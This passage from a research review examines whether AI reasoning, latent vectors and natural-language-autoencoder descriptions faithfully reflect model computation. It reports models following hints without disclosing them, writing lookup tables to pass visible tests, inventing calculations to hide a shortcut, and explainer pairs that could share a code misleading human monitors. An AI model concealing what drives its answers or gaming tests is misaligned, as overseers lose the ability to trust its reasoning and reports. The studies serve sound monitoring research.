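$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. KL-DE should be low, because hiding the prompt should make no difference if the reasoning is complete. KL-Nec should be high, because hiding the reasoning should make a large difference if the model needs it.

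The other kind uses gradients. For each token $t$, let $g_t$ be the sensitivity of the answer's loss to a small change in that token's input vector. Then

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{\sum_{t \in x} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in m} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t},$$

so the first is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity and the second is the reasoning's share.

Grad-DE and KL-DE cover different bypasses. The mask in KL-DE, like the one Wang and colleagues use, leaves open the route through the hidden states at the reasoning positions. The gradient at a prompt token includes the token's influence through those hidden states, so Grad-DE is closer to what one wants to measure if the channel is the written text. But the sums run over tokens without correcting for length, so a model that writes more reasoning will have a higher Grad-Nec, other things being equal.

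To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on exam questions with a hint in the prompt, keeping only cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so a good measure should rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The entropy measure and both gradient measures rated it that way. KL-Nec separated the two models clearly but rated DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful.

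One possible reason is that every case in this sample had a hint strong enough to change the answer. When the mask hides the reasoning, the model can still see the hint and may give the same answer because of it. KL-Nec would then be low even if the model had used its reasoning. KL-DE had a different problem. One model, trained to repair code, was nearly certain of most of its answers, and its KL-DE value depended heavily on exactly how certain it was.

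Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures. The support for this choice is weak, because the test compares only two models and a useless measure would order them correctly half the time. Acknowledging a hint is also closer to completeness than to necessity, so the test provides little evidence about whether Grad-Nec measures necessity.

### Counting only correct answers

Jia and Mu planted errors only in reasoning that had led to a correct answer. This makes the results easier to interpret, because the model starts with a right answer that the error could change, but it also changes which problems the score describes. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out how much the set of problems changes.

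For each problem, let $K = 1$ if the model answers the original correctly, and let $E = 1$ if it responds correctly to the intervention. A researcher who keeps only correct answers reports $P(E = 1 \mid K = 1)$, while the score over all problems is $P(E = 1)$. Since $P(E = 1 \mid K = 1) = \mathbb{E}[EK]/\mathbb{E}[K]$, the difference is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[EK]}{\mathbb{E}[K]} - \mathbb{E}[E] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[EK] - \mathbb{E}[E]\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{\mathbb{E}[K]} = \frac{\text{Cov}(E, K)}{P(K = 1)}.$$

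This follows from algebra and requires no assumptions about the model. Selecting correct answers raises the score if correctness and the score are positively correlated across problems, and makes no difference if they are uncorrelated.

They measured the effect on 1,000 arithmetic problems with GLM-5.3, which got 51.5% of the originals right. Its score was 50.7% on all problems and 58.1% on those it had answered correctly, a gap of 7.4 points. Three other models with imperfect accuracy had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the first two could easily be due to chance. Part of the gap arises because models are more likely to answer easier problems correctly. With GLM-5.3, differences in the number of operations in a problem accounted for 42.8% of the gap.

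These figures show how selection works, but they don't really measure faithfulness. Pan and Pan changed an intermediate value in the problem and posed the result as a new task, rather than editing the model's reasoning. A model that is good at arithmetic will do well on both versions, whether or not it uses the reasoning it writes.

When the intervention is on the reasoning itself, the gap can go the other way. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems directly from the question and ignores any edit to its reasoning on them. On the other 50 it follows every edit, but only half of its original answers are right. It then follows the edit on 50% of all problems, but on only 25 of the 75 it originally answered correctly, or 33%. The results of Somov and colleagues on code traces suggest that something like this happens, so nobody can correct the published scores without knowing the covariance.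 Scoring every problem is better, and is possible whenever a rule determines the right response to the edit.

### Reasoning in latent vectors

Researchers have run similar tests on Coconut and CODI, two kinds of model that reason in latent vectors. Coconut feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, and CODI learns to compress written reasoning into a few such states. Both have a well-defined channel with a fixed number of steps, but they can still read the prompt directly.

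Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one of six latent steps to zero and let the model compute the rest. In several models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers on school arithmetic, but mostly fewer than 10% on commonsense questions. These models do not produce vectors of zeros, but replacing the step with an average or adding noise gave a similar pattern across steps. The effect of a step often skipped the following ones and appeared much later, whereas in written reasoning it mostly passed from each step to the next.

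Removing a single step may understate the channel's role if the other steps can make up for it. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed all the steps from models based on GPT-2 small. Coconut's accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% on a task about finding paths through a graph, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. CODI's accuracy did not change on the graph task but fell from 41.8% to 25.6% on arithmetic.

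The graph result is surprising because earlier researchers had found signs of a search in Coconut's latent states on the same task: the states seemed to hold several candidate paths and gradually narrow them to the right one. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that had the same training schedule but did not feed its states back in. Whatever the pattern reflects, accuracy did not depend on the states that showed it.

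A model can also have a backup that it uses only when its latent steps are missing, so Aswal and colleagues tried a test closer to a swap. They ran the model on one prompt, saved the latent steps, and inserted them into a run on a different prompt. Then they measured how far the output moved back towards the first prompt's output. On the graph task, inserting the latent steps had no effect. On arithmetic, inserting all of them together recovered more of the first prompt's output in Coconut and CODI than inserting the prompt's states did. The same kind of model can therefore depend on its latent steps for one task and bypass them for another.

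Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, compared latent and written reasoning directly by exchanging the reasoning between exam questions from MMLU. They trained each of four models both to write its reasoning and to use Coconut's latent steps. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Answers changed, written | Answers changed, latent | Accuracy before and after, written | Accuracy before and after, latent |
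|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 17.9 | 62.8 → 43.4 | 60.9 → 61.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 73.1 | 7.8 | 75.2 → 25.3 | 39.7 → 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.3 | 11.4 | 75.2 → 37.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.9 | 23.1 | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.4 → 71.0 |

MMLU questions have four options. A model that took its answer entirely from another question's reasoning would still pick its original letter about a quarter of the time, so about 75% of its answers would change and its accuracy would fall to about 25%. The results for written reasoning in Llama 2 and Falcon 3 were very close to this. However, a model that guessed because the other question's reasoning confused it would produce the same figures. Zhang and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by checking how often the new answer matched the answer to the question the reasoning came from.

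The latent steps had much less influence, but the comparison may be unfair. The models had learned to use latent steps on a set of logic puzzles, which are a different kind of task from exam questions about history or medicine. The steps may have contained nothing useful for those questions.

Tests of latent reasoning about images have given similar results. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced the latent steps of four systems with several kinds of uninformative content, and every system kept roughly the same accuracy with at least one of them. The systems evidently did not need the original content to reach that accuracy, but, as with any favourable replacement, they may still have used it when it was there.

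*CALR* (2026) describes a system that reasons in continuous vectors before answering a question. When the experimenters deleted the vectors or replaced them with random ones of the same size, accuracy fell sharply. When they substituted vectors from a different problem, accuracy hardly changed. The system needed vectors of the right kind, but it made almost no use of the information in them about the problem. A researcher who had only deleted the vectors would have concluded that the answers depended on the reasoning.

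## Training a system to pass the test

Developers trained most of the language models in these experiments to give good answers, not to pass tests of whether the models use their reasoning. But a developer can also train a model to pass such a test. If the model then passes, does the training make that result more or less credible?

Ordinary training puts little pressure on a network to derive its answer from the text it has written, or to keep a concept in the unit named after it. If a developer adds that pressure and the network changes its computation to match, an explanation that claims this structure becomes true.

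But training only optimizes for passing the test. A network can pass by rerouting its computation or by learning to respond correctly to the particular interventions used in training. The digit network trained only on swaps within the same position did the second, and it failed most swaps on new images.

Both points can be right, because training changes how likely the system is to be faithful and also how much a pass shows. Suppose that 10% of ordinary models are faithful, and that faithful models pass a test 95% of the time and unfaithful ones 5%. The odds that a model that passes is faithful are

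$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.1,$$

which is a probability of 68%. Now suppose that training for the test makes 60% of models faithful, but also teaches most of the others to pass, so that the pass rates are 100% and 80%. The odds are then

$$\frac{0.60}{0.40} \times \frac{1.00}{0.80} \approx 1.9,$$

or 65%. The two probabilities are similar, but in the second case the test added only five points. The rest came from the assumption that the training works, and evidence for that has to come from somewhere else.

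### Four changes to the weight update

Jia and colleagues start from a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes several responses to each problem and a program scores them. The program then runs the model on these responses again and adjusts its weights to make the above-average ones more probable. Their four methods change only this last step.

1. **Update mask.** During the rerun, the program blocks attention from the answer positions to the prompt positions, as Wang and colleagues do while a model generates its answer. The update therefore favours getting the answer from the reasoning. When the model writes its next responses, the direct path is open again.
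2. **Gradient mask.** The rerun is normal, but the program treats the attention scores from answer to prompt positions as constants when it works out how to change the weights. It replaces each such score $z$ with $\text{sg}(z)$, where sg ("stop-gradient") keeps the value and blocks the training signal. Training therefore doesn't directly strengthen attention from the answer to the prompt, but it doesn't remove what is already there either.
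3. **Gradients from reasoning positions only.** For a layer with inputs $H$, weights $W$ and constant term $b$, the program computes

$$Y = (k \odot H)\,W + \big((1-k) \odot H\big)\,\text{sg}(W) + b,$$

where $k$ is 1 at reasoning positions and 0 elsewhere. The result is the same as usual, but only the reasoning positions contribute directly to the change in $W$.

4. **Adversarial perturbation (FACT).** The program estimates which small change to the prompt's hidden states would increase the loss $L$ most, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)$. It adds this change and trains the model to do well anyway. The words of the reasoning stay as they were, which makes them a safer source for the answer than the details of the prompt.

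None of these methods closes the bypass in the finished model, which can attend to the prompt as freely as before. The update mask also leaves open the route through the hidden states at the reasoning positions. In the third method, a weight change computed from the reasoning positions can still alter how the answer positions read the prompt, because the network uses the same weights at every position. The methods make one route easier to learn than the other, but a test is still needed to find out which one the model uses.

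They also differ in their computing requirements. The two masks don't work with the fast attention software that developers normally use, and the extra computation and memory they need grow with the square of the text's length. Jia and colleagues could not use them in their largest experiment, where responses were up to 10,000 tokens long.

### Disclosing a shortcut and avoiding it

In the first experiment, a one-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess at the answer. The guess was right 75% of the time, so the model could earn three quarters of the reward by copying it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and rarely mentioned them. All four methods made it mention the guess much more often. With gradients from reasoning positions only, the model was also clearly more accurate when the guess was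 wrong, so this method partly stopped it from using the shortcut.

The reasoning could mention the guess without that mention affecting the answer. To test this, Jia and colleagues changed the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning by reversing its sign, doubling it or replacing it with a random number. They then compared how far each change moved the model's answer distribution. After ordinary training, changes to the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. After training with the first three methods, changes to the reasoning had about as much effect as changes to the prompt, or more. The results for FACT were less uniform.

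This is useful evidence because none of the methods had trained the model on such edits. But a guess can be edited only if it appears in the reasoning, so the scores after ordinary training may be low partly because that model seldom mentioned the guess.

In the second experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It could cheat by writing a lookup table that returned the expected result for each visible test. Under every method, nearly all the programs eventually passed the visible tests, while accuracy on hidden tests levelled off near 0.32 and lookup tables became more common. The reasoning almost never contained the lookup table after ordinary training or the gradient mask, but it often did after the other three methods, most consistently with gradients from reasoning positions. A model with 12 billion parameters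 showed the same pattern.

Three of the methods made the model disclose its shortcut, but none stopped the model from using it. Disclosure helps a reviewer, who can read the reasoning and reject the program, but it doesn't help someone who only runs the program.

The reasoning also reveals less than the word "disclosure" suggests. The main measure counts a lookup table as disclosed if its code appears in both the reasoning and the answer, although a language model that judged the reasoning gave similar results. In a published example, the reasoning mentions ordinary faults, such as a failure to handle empty input, and then presents the lookup table as a corrected version. The model seems to have drafted its answer in the reasoning and copied it out. Its answer may then depend on the draft, and the model would do well on a test of that dependence, but the reasoning doesn't explain why it chose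 a lookup table.

The third experiment tested transfer from problems without hints to problems with wrong hints. Jia and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on mathematics problems without hints, using either ordinary training or gradients from reasoning positions only. They evaluated both versions on 1,000 problems with wrong hints added. The two were about equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. When the ordinary version followed a hint, its reasoning became less and less likely to reveal this as training went on. The other version's rate of explicit disclosure held steady, and its rate of implicit disclosure rose to around 0.9.

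The training therefore carried over to an influence it had never included, but it improved only disclosure. The 0.9 may overstate that disclosure, so the explicit rate is better evidence. In the arithmetic experiment, an implicit mention meant that the hint's value appeared somewhere in the reasoning. A model that follows a hint gives that value as its answer, so if the same definition applies here, reasoning that ended with the answer would count as a mention.

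### Depending on the presence of reasoning

Another approach is to reward the dependence itself. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried this on a model that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Its reward was

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,d),$$

where $d$ is 1 if finishing the reasoning leads to a different decision from cutting it short. A correct decision thus earned 1 point, or 1.3 if it depended on the rest of the reasoning. Held-out audits found no improvement in faithfulness.

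But a model can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of reasoning, whatever the reasoning contains. At moments when it should have stayed silent, the untrained model spoke 98.9% of the time without reasoning and 23.2% of the time with it. If cutting the reasoning short pushes the model back towards speaking all the time, many decisions will change regardless of what the missing text contained. To distinguish dependence on the reasoning's content from dependence on its presence, Mendi and Bent also replaced reasoning with neutral filler in their audits, but they did not include this comparison in the reward.

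### Teaching a model to follow edits

Somov and colleagues had a more precise target, since a fixed rule determines what the answer should be after each edit. Instructions to give the structure priority had inconsistent effects. For Qwen-3 8B, the strongest wording, in which the structure was called "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", raised $F_{\text{Strong}}$ (agreement both before and after an edit) from 0.52 to 0.63 on chemistry grading but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking. The same wording lowered Llama-3.1 8B's score from 0.27 to 0.17 on grading and raised it from 0.26 to 0.35 on fact-checking.

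They then trained the same two models by direct preference optimisation. Each training example is a prompt $x$ that contains an edited structure, with two possible responses. The preferred response $y^+$ follows from the edit, and the rejected response $y^-$ stubbornly keeps the original answer. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right),$$

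where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred response over the rejected one more than the original did.

The table gives the scores before and after this training. As before, $F_{\text{ID}}$ measures agreement before any edit, and the last column is $F_{\text{Strong}}$ divided by $F_{\text{ID}}$:

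| Model | Task | $F_{\text{ID}}$ | $F_{\text{Strong}}$ | Consistent cases that followed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | Chemistry grading | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 | 83% → 85% |
| Qwen-3 8B | Fact-checking | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 43% → 31% |
| Qwen-3 8B | Table statements | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 68% → 79% |
| Qwen-3 8B | Code output | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 55% → 62% |
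| Llama-3.1 8B | Chemistry grading | 0.35 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.29 | 77% → 94% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Fact-checking | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.26 → 0.29 | 51% → 58% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Table statements | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.18 | 85% → 82% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Code output | 0.32 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.34 | 69% → 83% |

Somov and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation substantially improves faithfulness, and their main example is the rise from 0.52 to 0.73 on chemistry grading. But nearly all of that rise came from the model's grades matching its own checklist more often before any edit. When the two already matched, the grades followed edits about as often as they had before training.

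The share in the last column rose in six of the eight rows, so the training probably had some of the intended effect. Llama's apparent gain on code is unreliable because $F_{\text{Strong}}$ had a standard deviation of 0.14 across three training runs. On fact-checking, Qwen's accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92 while it became less responsive to edits. This may be because when an edit corrects a wrong structure, the preferred response is also the right answer, so the training can teach the task itself.

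The evaluation used the same two kinds of edit as before, corrections and counterfactual changes. Somov and colleagues report no test of the trained models on a kind of edit absent from their training. For chemistry grading, such a test could add an item to the checklist, or change the student's answer while keeping the checklist fixed. The second change should not affect the grade. It would be especially informative because a model can learn to follow an edited checklist and still let the student's answer influence the grade.

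### Transfer to other kinds of intervention

The clearest sign that training on one kind of edit also increases sensitivity to another comes from Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*. They replaced one reasoning step at a time with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and measured how much less probable its original answer became. They then fine-tuned the model on the continuations where the probability had dropped substantially, leaving out extreme cases that were mostly incoherent. The trained models became more sensitive to these replacements and also to truncation, which removes a step and everything after it and was not part of the training. The truncation score rose for all three models on all three sets of questions. For Qwen3-8B on school arithmetic, the drop in log-probability grew from 3.47 to 4.66.

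Neither edit has a predicted answer, however, so a model that had only become easier to disrupt would also score higher. Another problem is that Swaroop and colleagues fine-tuned the comparison models on final answers alone, which may have weakened those models' use of reasoning. In the conversation task, Mendi and Bent found that training only on the final decision badly damaged the model's performance when it reasoned first. The new training may also reduce accuracy. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change, but their table shows Mistral-7B at 0.41 on school arithmetic, against 0.50 for its comparison model, with error ranges that don't overlap.

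Training can also fail to transfer in unexpected cases. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add cues to questions, such as a user's opinion about the answer. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts what it would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence and is then trained on the new version.

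This worked well for the cues used in training. On a set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the second model caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement also carried over to six unseen cues. But all of these cues supported an answer. For cues that opposed one, the score, which combines catching real influence with avoiding false alarms, rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for supporting cues. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer from training on cues to more general changes to the question, or the reverse. As in the code-repair experiment, the aim was disclosure, so a trained model may still defer to the cues it mentions.

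### When strictly trained networks meet new replacements

Gupta and colleagues' small networks allow a closer look because their designers know which nodes should matter. Strict training used swaps to make the unaligned nodes inert. To check whether this had worked, Gupta and colleagues replaced each node with its mean and, separately, with zero.

Under mean replacement, unaligned nodes had about as little effect as under swaps. Under zero replacement, half of the 16 networks had at least one unaligned node that changed the output. The effect was largest in a network that tracks the balance of opening and closing brackets, where the median unaligned node changed 75% of the outputs.

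Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks may not entirely implement the intended circuits, or that the result may confirm the common view that setting nodes to zero is an unreliable test. The second explanation seems to account for much of the result, since setting nodes to zero removes the constant contributions that strict training allows. The two networks with the largest effects both output a number, so even a small shift counted as a change.

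A result in their appendix supports the first reading. When they replaced all the unaligned nodes with their means at once, accuracy fell in most of the networks. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% among the networks that output a category. In the network that computes the fraction of tokens that are the letter x, only 28.9% of the outputs stayed within 0.1 of their original values. Replacing a node that never varied with its mean would change nothing, so many of these nodes presumably do vary with the input, by amounts too small to matter one at a time. Gupta and colleagues caution that replacing many nodes at once can create unfamiliar states. Even so, training on single nodes doesn't seem to have stopped the nodes from affecting the output as a group.

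### Interventions kept out of training

A fair test of a trained system therefore needs kinds of interventions that were not used in training. If training replaced one node at a time, the test should replace several. If training edited the message, the test should also change the input while keeping the message fixed. If the model was trained with an attention mask, the test could supply the reasoning from another problem and check whether the model gives that problem's answer.

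The explanation must still predict a result for the new intervention. Setting a node to zero is different from swapping it, but a faithful network with a constant contribution can fail that test. The prediction should also be specific. Mendi and Bent gave the bonus for any changed decision, but a requirement to reach a particular answer would have been harder to satisfy without using the content.

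Ideally, the developer chooses the test before training and repeats the training several times. Mendi and Bent found that differences between runs with the same reward were large enough to be mistaken for an effect of the reward. If the system fails, the developer can add the failed intervention to the training, as Gupta and colleagues did when they began to swap random groups of nodes in later networks. This may well improve the system, but the next test has to use a different intervention.

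## Explainers that work through a bottleneck

All the channels so far belonged to the model that produced the output, so editing the message could change the output. An explainer instead reads activations from another model, called the subject model. Let $h$ be one of those activations and $r$ everything else that the subject model's output $y$ depends on. The explainer's encoder turns $h$ into a message $m$, and its decoder turns the message, often together with a question $q$, into an answer $a$:

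$$y = f(h, r), \qquad m = e(h), \qquad a = d(m, q).$$

Editing the message can change only the explainer's answer, not $y$, as in the arrangement that Koh and colleagues wrote as $c \leftarrow x \rightarrow y$. If the decoder has no other source of information about $h$, the explainer also passes every whole-message swap automatically. These interventions show what the decoder uses, not what the subject model uses.

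### A short list of concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built an explainer for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. It works in four steps:

1. The subject model reads a text, and the encoder takes its activation at each token from layer 15.
2. The encoder compares the activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts. It keeps the 16 largest scores and sets the others to zero.
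3. It converts these 16 scores into a vector that the decoder can take as input.
4. The decoder, a copy of the subject model with a small set of extra weights, receives these vectors and a question about the subject model, and writes an answer.

The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pass on information that helps with many questions. The decoder never receives the original activations.

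To train both parts, Huang and colleagues cut web pages into passages of three segments, each 16 tokens long. The subject model reads the first two segments, the encoder passes on concepts from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. With $s_t$ as the tokens of the third segment, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_d\big(s_t \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1},\, e(h)\big).$$

They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the subject model assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

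The loss measures how well the decoder predicts the web page, not the subject model's output. A decoder can therefore do well by inferring the topic from the concepts and continuing the text from its own knowledge, even if the subject model would have written something else. Huang and colleagues also tried matching the subject model's predictions, with slightly worse results. The later questions are closer to the subject model's behaviour because their dataset includes only conversations in which its replies consistently revealed the assumption.

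The explainer can reveal things that the subject model does not report. In one test, the subject model received a secret hint with the answer to a question about prime numbers. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever calculation, while the decoder often mentioned the hint. In another test, the experimenters tricked the subject model into giving dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder recognised the harmful request half of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method. But the bottleneck also lost information, since removing it at test time more than tripled the recognition rate for one kind of trick.

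It is harder to establish whether these answers explain the subject model's behaviour. When the subject model refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability in about half of the cases. For 48 of the 50 requests, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support because a separate procedure wrote the descriptions. It supports the claim that legal information is present, but the requests were about crimes, so a legal concept might be active whatever the reason for the refusal.

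The evidence about arithmetic is better. The subject model often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such cases. Earlier researchers had corrected these errors by suppressing neurons related to dates in the subject model. Without that intervention, the decoder's answer would have remained a guess about the cause.

People may also misread the list itself. In one example, the subject model assumed that a user who asked about hormonal imbalances was a man. The relevant concepts had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which was in the question. The decoder presumably takes them as signs of a male user, but someone reading the descriptions would learn only about two names. Nor is a short list necessarily a small message. The choice of 16 concepts out of 32,768 can encode

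$$\log_2 \binom{32768}{16} \approx 196 \text{ bits}$$

per token, even without the scores, and about 17 bits are enough to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000.

### Text in place of an activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary text as its bottleneck. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $m$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector $g(m)$. Training minimises the squared distance between this vector and the original:

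$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\| h - g(m) \|^2\,\right].$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's public announcement of the method, says this target is used because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. An explanation therefore counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

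The loss does not require readable text. When the developers started from plain copies of the subject model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained it on summaries that another Claude model had written. A penalty then discouraged it from drifting away from that style. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\| h - g(m) \|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\| h - \bar{h} \|^2},$$

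where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. It is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average and 1 for a perfect one. The initial training typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic's researchers used the descriptions to audit models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples with the prompt translated into English but the response left in the original language. The descriptions also contain many false details, such as quotations that are not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading them for recurring themes and checking any hypothesis by other means.

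### Putting the rebuilt activation back

A researcher can link an NLA to the subject model by putting the rebuilt activation back into it. The researcher runs the subject model, replaces $h$ with $g(m)$ at the same layer and token position, and lets the remaining layers run. The difference from the ordinary output is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(h, r)\,\|\,f(g(m), r)\big).$$

During this run, the description serves as a channel inside the subject model. Huang and colleagues used the same comparison to train some of the concept dictionaries they tested their own against. Their own concept decoder does not reconstruct an activation, so it produces nothing to put back into the subject model.

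The put-back test can disagree with FVE. Suppose an activation has two independent parts. The first has a variance of 9 and no effect on the output, while the second has a variance of 1 and determines the output. A description that captures only the first part has an FVE of 0.9, yet putting its reconstruction back removes the part that determines the output. A description that captures only the second part has an FVE of 0.1 and leaves the output unchanged.

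A small difference in the output is still weak evidence if only one activation was replaced. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that one activation does not determine the computation in later layers, because those layers also attend to earlier token positions. When the model writes later words, it can also use the hidden states at earlier positions and those in the lower layers at the replaced position. These hidden states belong to $r$ and keep their original values, so they can act as a bypass.

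A put-back test needs a control that replaces the original activation with the average activation. Suppose the subject model gives the word "rabbit" a probability of 0.90 with the original activation and 0.88 with the rebuilt one. If the average activation gives 0.87, almost all of the information about the rabbit was coming from somewhere other than this activation, so the 0.88 is little evidence that the rebuild succeeded.

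To close the bypass, the researcher would have to replace the activations at every position in the layer, including those of each new word the model writes. Every later layer would then depend only on rebuilt activations. This would take a lot of compute, since the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Reconstruction errors would also affect the whole text at once.

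### Editing the description

A more specific test is to edit the description before rebuilding the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the description suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words throughout the description to refer to a mouse, then put the rebuilt activation into the model. The rhyme did not change. With the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, the same procedure consistently produced "mouse", as long as the NLA worked on the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning. The failure on Opus 4.6 could be due to a bypass, a poor reconstruction or the wrong layer.

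They had more success with Opus 4.6 when they kept the original activation and added the difference between the two reconstructions:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{g(m') - g(m)}{\|g(m') - g(m)\|},$$

where $m'$ is the edited description. This worked about half of the time. It is an easier test than putting the activation back, since $h'$ still contains whatever the description missed, and the experimenter chooses the strength $\alpha$. It is also possible that the edit simply made the word "mouse" more likely.

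Another edit avoids that last problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The experimenters changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at one token of the system prompt, then added the resulting difference to that activation. Odd answers were then more common than when they added a random vector. The edit gave the model no odd number to copy, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the behaviour was fragile, and the experimenters could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

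### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) that reconstruction is the wrong standard for an explanation. Suppose a description has two clauses: the state responds to words like "sorry", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. An auditor cares about the second clause, but a false claim about the state's purpose could score just as well if its wording led the reconstructor to a similar vector.

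This seems right about the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which might suggest that the reconstruction depends on whether the claims are true. Šekrst and Geld answer that false claims close to the subject of the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, as expected if only closeness counted. The claims in that experiment were about the text, not the model's reasoning. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

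Šekrst and Geld are less persuasive about the reward experiment. They accept that it shows a causal connection between the state and the choice, but object that the state might represent the instructions rather than a belief about rewards. An auditor may not need to settle that, because a description that correctly predicts how the answer will change has passed the kind of test they ask for, whatever the state is called. They propose editing the clause about the state's role. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is no evidence for the clause. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation and check whether the model behaves as the clause predicts.

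Their concern is strongest where no such prediction is available. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to find signs that a model suspected it was being tested. These signs became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and more common when they steered the model towards that suspicion. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way.

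### Codes that two networks share

Denamganaï approaches the problem through emergent communication, the study of how agents that are trained together develop a language. Two networks can agree on a code that works perfectly between them and misleads everyone else. Let $\sigma$ be any reversible relabelling of texts. If the verbalizer applies $\sigma$ to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it before reading, the reconstruction is

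$$g\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(m))\big) = g(m).$$

Every reconstruction score stays the same, but if $\sigma$ swaps "rewarded" and "penalised", a person reading the descriptions will be wrong each time one of those words appears. So even a perfect reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that people read the text correctly.

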